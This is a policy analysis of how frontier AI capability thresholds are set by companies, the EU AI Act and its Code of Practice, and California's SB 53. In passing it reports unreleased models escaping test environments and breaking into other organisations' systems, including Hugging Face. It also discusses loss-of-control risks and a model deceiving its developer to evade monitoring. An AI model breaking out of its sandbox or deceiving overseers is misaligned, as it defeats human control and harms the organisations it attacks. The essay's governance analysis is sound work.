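Anthropic used a biological threshold when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. At the time, it grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and a model that crossed the lower biological threshold needed the third level, ASL-3. ASL-3 included classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content, and tighter security for the model's weights.

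When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required it either to show that the model was well short of the threshold or to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. It therefore needed the safeguards if it was unsure. In one trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and plans by people who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent. Each group had only about ten people, and writing a plan is much easier than acquiring a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and activated ASL-3 without deciding whether it had.

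Outsiders contributed to the evidence. Government institutes in the United States and Britain tested the model before release, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. But Anthropic chose the tests, decided which results would be worrying and weighed the results against one another. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

It hardly mattered who made this decision, because a false alarm would have cost Anthropic some money and irritated some biologists but endangered no one. A change Anthropic made eight days earlier, on 14 May, is more troubling. The ASL-3 security standard had until then excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for hostile states. Anthropic amended it so that it no longer had to protect the model weights against any sophisticated insider. The company argued that the biological danger came from large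 numbers of users getting past the safeguards rather than from a stolen model, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. This is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, and did not have to persuade anyone outside its own governance.

Who judges matters more when a company decides that a model has *not* crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for its more capable models. But the more subjective a judgement becomes, the weaker the case for leaving it to a company that benefits from a particular answer.

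OpenAI also chose caution when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, treating the product as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A year later it was not cautious enough in cybersecurity, and one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Pachocki explained that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Developers probably do know their models best, but this incident suggests they may still not know them well enough, which weakens the argument that they should set the thresholds.

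### What the companies promised in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Each also promised to define the thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate", and to explain how it had arrived at them.

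That promise only partly meets the objection about legitimacy. A government that helps to choose a threshold answers to voters for it, but the words "as appropriate" let the company decide when to ask for input, and the company can ignore that input. People outside its home country still have no say.

According to METR, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, and nine of those contained capability thresholds. METR compares the frameworks under nine headings, including accountability, which all twelve address, but no heading covers who helped to choose the thresholds. There is little sign of outside help in the passages METR quotes on how the nine companies define their thresholds. OpenAI names its own Safety Advisory Group as the approver. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promises to develop its evaluations with input from relevant experts.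 No company mentions its home government in these passages. This is consistent with SaferAI's low scores for outside consultation.

Companies have done little to show that anything changed after Seoul. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported its progress on the commitments and pointed to its Preparedness Framework. It had first issued that framework in December 2023, five months before the Seoul meeting, so the framework can't be evidence of consultation under the Seoul commitments. OpenAI revised it two months after the Paris summit, but the thresholds in the new version still came through its internal group.

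Governments may have influenced the thresholds in private. The American institute has had agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since August 2024, and its testers have probably discussed with the companies what level of capability is dangerous. But testing a model is different from choosing the threshold, and readers can't tell from the frameworks whether any government asked for a stricter one. METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, has had the most visible outside influence.

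### Rivals writing definitions together

The companies have consulted one another more openly than they have consulted governments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum is a non-profit association funded by its member companies. Its founders and several philanthropists also put more than $10 million into a fund for independent safety research. Governments, smaller developers and members of the public can talk to the Forum but are not members.

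In its February 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommended capability thresholds as a compromise between compute and risk thresholds. It wrote that setting risk thresholds involves difficult value judgements and should follow a "multilateral discussion" among people from across the AI lifecycle, but it did not ask for such a discussion about capability thresholds. A capability threshold also depends on a tolerance for risk, even if nobody writes that tolerance down as a number. The Forum's approach would therefore let companies decide how much risk to accept without wider discussion, as long as they left the number implicit in a capability threshold.

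The Forum's later technical report handles this problem better because it splits the thresholds in members' frameworks into two kinds. An enabling capability threshold identifies an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology. An acceptable deployment threshold sets how low the remaining risk must be, after safeguards are added, for the company to release a model that has crossed the capability threshold. A similar criterion governs further training.

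In the outbreak example, safeguards that stopped nine in ten attackers cut a model's extra deaths from 1,000 a year to 100. Whether 100 is few enough depends on the company's tolerance for risk, which it sets in its deployment threshold. Forum members word these thresholds vaguely. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" it, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Engineers and biologists could agree completely about what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, and still not know whether these words allow its release.

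The report also describes a disagreement among the members about the baseline. A company can compare the risk after releasing its model with the risk at a fixed date or with the risk from what is already available. The first method measures the total increase in risk. With the second, each model can stay within the limit while the total keeps growing, as with the five releases that together added 500 expected deaths. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

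Members of the Frontier Model Forum use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's biological help with the tools of 2021, while Microsoft compares it with current tools, including models that anyone can download. Meta looks for outcomes that are "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve them with existing tools, including other companies' models. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's, even if the companies agreed about what it can do. Even with a fixed baseline for capability, OpenAI can still relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release.

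A shared definition would remove these discrepancies. If every company meant the same thing by a novice and measured uplift from the same year, a regulator or journalist could see which company was the strictest. Companies would also find it harder to gain an advantage by quietly adopting a looser definition, and they could pool what they know about attackers. So far the Forum has mostly surveyed its members' practices and proposed common terms, without binding anyone to a common threshold.

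Joint definitions could also be criticised as industry capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. The definitions could favour the Forum's members by being lenient or by requiring tests that only large companies can afford. They could also gain legal force without any public body choosing them, because state laws in California, New York and Illinois refer to industry best practice.

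The report contains some support for the charge. Among other objections, it argues that a fixed baseline could "handicap development" if less careful companies kept going. It also suggests that developers could commit to standards as strict as the current industry baseline. If every company relaxed its safeguards at once, they would all still meet that commitment, whether or not the remaining safeguards were adequate.

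However, the Frontier Model Forum has publicised risk creep and plainly set out its members' inconsistencies, which a lobby group intent on keeping control would have little reason to do. It also concedes the main point of the legitimacy objection, writing that developers can be open about their thresholds but that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable "requires inclusive public discourse" and suitable governance structures. Six companies that agree on a risk tolerance have no more right to impose it than one company does, and the Forum doesn't claim otherwise.

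Joint work by rival companies is useful for defining capabilities and tests, where their knowledge is relevant and outsiders can check the definitions. The danger of capture is greatest in deciding how much risk to tolerate. Common definitions would even help someone else take over that decision, because a public limit on expected deaths would then mean the same thing at every company. But a concession in a report does not commit the members to anything, and for now they still set the tolerance in their own frameworks.

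### Evaluators with an employee's access

In September 2026 the companies began to offer outsiders more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that he was alarmed because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident suggested that a more capable group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee, without waiting for other companies or for a law. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic and other companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

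On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's business is helping companies and governments use AI, which gives it practical knowledge but also an interest in their using more of it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

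In October Anthropic started giving METR the same kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for choosing evaluators, including expertise and independence, which among other things rules out holding equity in the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR had sent six people and that Anthropic couldn't veto publication of their conclusions.

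METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, since a report that sped up a rival would defeat its purpose. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. Readers still have to trust METR on the most important points, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic.

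METR's access has already led to a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Without the access, METR would have had much less evidence to challenge Anthropic's assessment.

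Anthropic still controlled the threshold and had reworded its definition of automated AI research on 8 July, a week before the date of those models. METR can dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold and say publicly that the threshold is bad, but it cannot change the threshold or make Anthropic act, because the job Amodei described is to check a company against its own commitments.

The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison apply capital requirements written by public authorities, but METR has no threshold set by a public body to apply at Anthropic. When its evaluators agree that a risk is "low", they are relying partly on their own judgement of how much risk is tolerable.

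## The European Union: a negotiated code with thresholds left to providers

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, can read a company's safety framework without redactions, demand the reasoning behind it and test the model. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply. But neither has written a capability threshold. Under the Code of Practice, which most leading Western developers have signed, each company decides which abilities are dangerous and how much risk is acceptable, and must give the Office its reasons.

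### The AI Act and the 10²⁵ presumption

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

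As of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 51* still has the original figure and requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Commission could also add benchmarks and other indicators, which would amount to a capability threshold set by a public body. That threshold would determine which models the duties apply to, but not when a model is too dangerous to release.

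The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter asked for a change on the day it came out. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover more than the most advanced models. Their suggestions included considering capabilities as well as computation and giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

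The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four duties for companies in the class. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to break the safeguards; assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level"; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The article does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

Until the EU publishes a formal standard, a company can show that it meets these duties by following an approved code of practice. Following a formal standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, but following the Code is only evidence, and not conclusive evidence. A company that follows neither must convince the Commission by "alternative adequate means". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Other companies must explain how their own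 measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### How the Code was drafted

Under the Act, the AI Office may invite model providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and the rest of industry "may support the process" (Springlex, *Article 56 Codes of practice*).

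The Office appointed 13 independent experts, rather than either side, to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Three of the groups, chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, worked on systemic risk, covering its assessment, technical safeguards and governance. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had co-written with Leonie Koessler the 2024 paper arguing that regulators should ideally set the limits on risk.

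The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, two months after the legal deadline. They revised each draft after receiving comments. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists a survey, the working groups and separate workshops for providers as the channels for the last round of comments. That draft had 16 commitments on systemic risk and the final text has 10, although merging commitments can shorten a list without weakening it.

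The separate workshops drew the sharpest complaints. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued that the companies had privileged access to the chairs while civil society had little chance to speak, and that this weakened the text. In March, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act had protested that the third draft made it voluntary to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

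The companies said they had too little influence. Google said it would sign because the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals than the EU's starting point, but it still feared that the Code would slow AI development in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave the critics some support when she recommended the Code to providers. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quoted her as saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs."

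The companies' access to the drafting process does not prove that they influenced the Code. Their discretion over acceptable risk was not a late concession, since Lexis+, a legal news service, described a draft from before the May 2025 deadline that already asked providers to define which risks were acceptable. Separate workshops were reasonable for questions about testing, but not for deciding how much risk is tolerable. The Code left that decision open, which gave each company more influence over it than any workshop could have.

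### Who signed

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that the copyright rules were overreach and that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek haven't signed either. All of them must still meet the Act's obligations for any model in the class that they offer in the EU.

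xAI accepted the safety chapter and rejected the rest of the code, so the safety chapter evidently wasn't its main objection. A chapter that set a maximum number of expected deaths might have met more resistance. Signatories can withdraw at any time, so the drafters had a reason to write terms that the companies would keep.

### What the safety chapter requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to have its framework in force at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. The signatory must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

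Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Each company must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes privacy, discrimination and democratic processes. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the Code appeared, but as a signatory it must now assess manipulation.

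For each risk, the company describes how the harm might come about and estimates its probability and severity. This goes beyond the usual comparison of test results with capability thresholds, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out. But the estimate can be a word rather than a number. Samwald and colleagues give the example "moderate", which two companies could use for very different numbers of deaths.

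The company then defines "systemic risk tiers", the Code's name for capability thresholds. Tiers are compulsory for the four listed risks. The company must define them by what a model can do, but may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must also be measurable, a word the Code's glossary doesn't define.

At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. If a company's only biological tier is the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and its newest model crosses it, further progress in biology would trigger nothing. The rule requires the company to define a higher tier, perhaps for helping experts design new pathogens, before it has a model that can do so. The company must also forecast when it will exceed the highest tier it has reached. Nothing determines how far away the next tier should be, so a company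 could set it at an ability it doesn't expect for years.

Defining risk tiers in advance leaves companies less room to make convenient judgements later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that companies choose the level of risk they accept but can't then adjust it freely when a release is due. They can amend the framework, but must record how and why and send the new version to the AI Office. In 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard just before having to meet it. It could still do that under the Code, but it would have to explain the change to a regulator within days.

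When a company applies its criteria, it must add a safety margin to allow for abilities that emerge after testing, abilities that tests fail to reveal, and safeguards that attackers get around. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not continue to develop, sell or use the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

A company must send the AI Office a report on each model. The report must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It is due by the time the model goes on sale. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim report without delay. The company doesn't need the Office's approval to release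 the model.

The company must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model's abilities, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. The evaluators have no say in where the tiers are set.

Companies must disclose less about outside influence than the Seoul commitments would suggest. The framework must describe whether, and by what process, input from governments and other outsiders affects the decision to go ahead with a model. A company that consults nobody can comply by saying so. The duty also doesn't cover advice on where to draw the tiers, which was the subject of the Seoul commitments. The public sees only a summary of the framework and reports, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

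### Which of the six decisions the Code fixes

| Decision | Settled by the Act and the Code | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Four risks that every signatory must assess, and a procedure for finding others | The scenarios, and how severe a harm must be |
| Tolerance | A duty to state and justify criteria and add a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable, and how wide the margin is |
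| Capability | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, including one not yet reached | Which abilities, and at what level |
| Test | State-of-the-art methods and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Which tests, and what result means that a model has reached a tier |
| Consequence | No further development, sale or use while the risk is unacceptable | Which safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| Revision | A yearly review, reasons for each change and a copy for the AI Office | The change itself, including a looser tier |

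Under the Code, companies no longer have full control over which harms they must consider, and they can't drop cyberattacks or manipulation from their lists. They still decide almost entirely how much risk to tolerate, although the legitimacy objection applies fully to that decision. The Code's most detailed rules are on testing, where it suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks.

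The Code comes closest to setting an acceptable level of risk in a rule about older models. A company can skip parts of the process for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". Any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about how it works and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 were on sale by then. In effect, the rule makes whatever risk the market had reached that summer acceptable, though no one had argued that this was the right level. It does guard against gradual increases in risk, because a newer model must go through the full assessment before it can become a reference.

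A signatory no longer has to meet the Code's security requirements for a model if anyone can download a more capable one. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but it means a developer can loosen other companies' security duties by releasing a stronger open model.

### The scientific panel and the Commission's powers

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. They serve for two years at a time, with at most three from any country, and most work in academia, according to the Commission. Samwald, Bengio and Anderljung are members, so some of the people who drafted the Code now advise on enforcing the AI Act.

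The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires the support of a majority of members, which means at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The experts can act on their own view of the danger without showing that the model has crossed its developer's threshold. This is the only part of the European system where outsiders can apply a standard that no company wrote. The Commission then decides whether to act on the alert.

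The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate or impose fines for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*). The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

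The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the company offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. A safeguard the company had chosen would then become a legal obligation, after a public authority had judged it good enough.

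### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first use of these powers concerns the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the EU was investigating both companies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission hasn't announced a formal investigation of either company.

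Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that there is a dispute over whether the Act covers the incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. An unreleased model in a test seems to fit that description. But the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

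Both companies signed the Code, which applies to development before release and requires them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But a voluntary code can't extend the reach of the Act. Whether the Act exempts development before release matters a great deal for thresholds, because a model usually crosses one inside the company, months before anyone can buy it. If the exemption covers that period, the Commission can examine a company's judgement only after release, when the most dangerous stage of development may be over.

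### Whether the AI Office can reject a weak justification

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office is enforcing definitions over which it has little power. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, as if the model could have done the task. She accepts that this cautious choice is defensible. But it treats underestimating the model's abilities as a worse mistake than overestimating them, and OpenAI presented it like any other detail of its method. She thinks companies make dozens of such choices that a general duty to justify their criteria doesn't bring to light.

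The AI Office can judge a threshold without having written it. It can reject a tier that nobody could measure, a safety margin with no reasoning behind it, or a test in which the evaluators stopped too early. It also receives every signatory's framework unredacted, which no evaluator inside a single company does. If a model must give novices far more help to reach one company's biological tier than to reach another's, officials can ask the first company to explain the difference. If their own evaluation alarms them, they can demand safeguards even when the company has fully followed its framework.

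This reply works for badly reasoned thresholds but is much weaker against a well-reasoned one that accepts too much risk. In the outbreak example, one company might accept 10 extra expected deaths a year and another 1,000, both with measurable tiers, competent tests and generous margins. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit that would rule out 1,000. The Code often asks for "appropriate" measures, which it defines by their purpose and the best available methods. It defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept among themselves. It often demands the state of the art, which goes further, but that is also a standard for methods rather than for acceptable risk. An official who turned the second company down would have to apply their own risk tolerance in a decision about one company, probably after the model was on sale. The company could argue in court, with some justification,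 that nobody had published the limit it was supposed to meet.

METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework, drawn mainly from the final Code. It warned that the template might not fully comply, and said it didn't believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. A provider can evidently fill in the Code's headings without settling what level of risk is acceptable.

The AI Office can reject bad reasoning only if it has staff who can recognise it. The Code's chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and worried that nobody there had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

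Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points at which companies make value judgements, and that companies state what they decided at each one and why. Regulators could then compare companies and challenge the outliers. She would not have regulators set fixed safety standards, which she considers too optimistic when the technology moves so fast. That objection is weaker against a public limit on expected deaths than against fixed tests. Under her proposal, the Office would see that one company accepts 100 times as many deaths as another, but it would have no rule for choosing between them.

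The Commission has some ways to set a common threshold. It must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027, but signatories can decline to sign a stricter version. Under Article 56, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, it can also give a code general validity throughout the EU, though that would only extend the current open criteria to companies such as Meta. The same article, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, says the Commission may write common rules itself if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. In 2025 the Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board confirmed that the current Code was adequate.

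## California, New York and Illinois: the law defines the harm and the developer draws the line

Three American states now regulate frontier models, and all three leave the capability threshold to the developer, much as the EU does. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which did not become law. Under it, a court could have ruled that a model was too dangerous to release.

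### What SB 1047 would have let the state decide

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred a developer from releasing one that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. California's Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking this rule, so a court, rather than the developer, would ultimately have decided how much risk was unreasonable. However, nobody would have known the limit in advance.

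A state agency would have had a smaller role. From 2027 it could have changed the computing figure every year, written rules for auditors and issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. It could not have replaced that figure with a measure of capability. Critics saw this as a serious flaw, according to a review of state bills by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. They argued that as training methods improved, the bill might cover routine models and miss smaller ones with dangerous abilities.

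Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and convened a working group of researchers to propose an alternative. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. A month later, Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to incorporate the findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and its approach very light-touch. The new bill dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

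### Whom SB 53 covers and which harms count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The operation count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the original training run.

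A computing threshold still misses capable models trained with less computing power. In a separate analysis, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's models fell below the line, although government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. Even companies that the law covers need only apply their frameworks to models above the line. If, as Anthropic says, most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the law doesn't require Anthropic's framework to cover them, even the ones that advanced the frontier.

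The figure may also come to cover too many models. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had crossed the line. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, and she cites a projection of more than 200 such models by 2030. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can make them.

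The law is most specific about harm. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
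- carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Elected lawmakers have decided which harms count, a decision no company had the right to make alone. Their list excludes a hundred separate attacks that each kill ten people, and any harm from the federal government's lawful activity, however many people it affects.

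The definition also includes a baseline, which members of the Frontier Model Forum disagree about. A developer may disregard information that anyone can find in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't discount a dangerous answer just because a rival's chatbot already gives it. Microsoft's baseline is looser than California's because it includes downloadable models. California's rule removes one cause of risk creep, but only for information, not for practical help such as operating laboratory equipment.

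California's definition does not set an acceptable level of risk. The 50 deaths specify how severe an incident must be, but the only reference to its probability is the word "material", which the law leaves undefined. In the invented outbreak example, an attack that kills 100,000 people clearly counts as a catastrophe, but the law does not specify whether a model may add 10 expected deaths a year from such attacks, or 1,000.

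### The threshold clause

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics. One is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to determine whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer may use several tiers of thresholds.

This wording obliges a company to have a threshold, because it can't describe how it defines something that doesn't exist. But the developer sets the threshold, and its duty is to describe it. One company might set its biological threshold at helping a science graduate make a known pathogen, and another at helping a complete beginner do it alone in a weekend. Both can describe their methods fully and keep to what they wrote, but the second may never have to act on its threshold.

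Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) goes further, arguing that the law would let a company write in effect that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". That is probably an exaggeration where thresholds are concerned, since the Attorney General could call a framework with no threshold incomplete. But the group is right that the law sets no minimum, and that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale therefore has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it, beyond whatever its own framework promises. The EU's Code at least forbids signatories to keep selling a model whose risk fails their own criteria.

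The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a public body published a capability threshold, every large developer would have to explain how it had responded, but would not have to adopt the threshold. Until then, the clause mostly directs companies to practices they already share, including any definitions the Frontier Model Forum agrees on. The legislature's findings describe the companies' voluntary frameworks as an industry best practice.

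A developer may change its threshold at any time. It must review its framework at least once a year and, after a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change and its justification four weeks later.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 may apply to a company's models earlier than the EU's AI Act does. The developer's framework must cover extensive use of a model inside the company. Every three months, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It doesn't have to send the full assessment, and it can propose a different reasonable schedule.

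Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, so that incident seems to fall outside the definition unless the model deceived OpenAI along the way.

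A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents are covered, though California's general whistleblower law still protects others. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

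An employee on a company's biological testing team could use this protection to report that the company's threshold is dangerously high, even if the company has complied with it. But the Attorney General could do little with the report, because the law provides fines for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking one's own framework, but not for setting a bad threshold. The Attorney General could pass the warning to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, which would need some other power to act on it.

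The maximum fine is $1 million for each violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The EU's maximum for a company of that size is €15 million.

### What companies published in 2026

The leading developers didn't need to change much to comply with SB 53. They already had frameworks with thresholds, and the law lets them include the transparency report for a new model in its system card, the document of test results they already published at launch.

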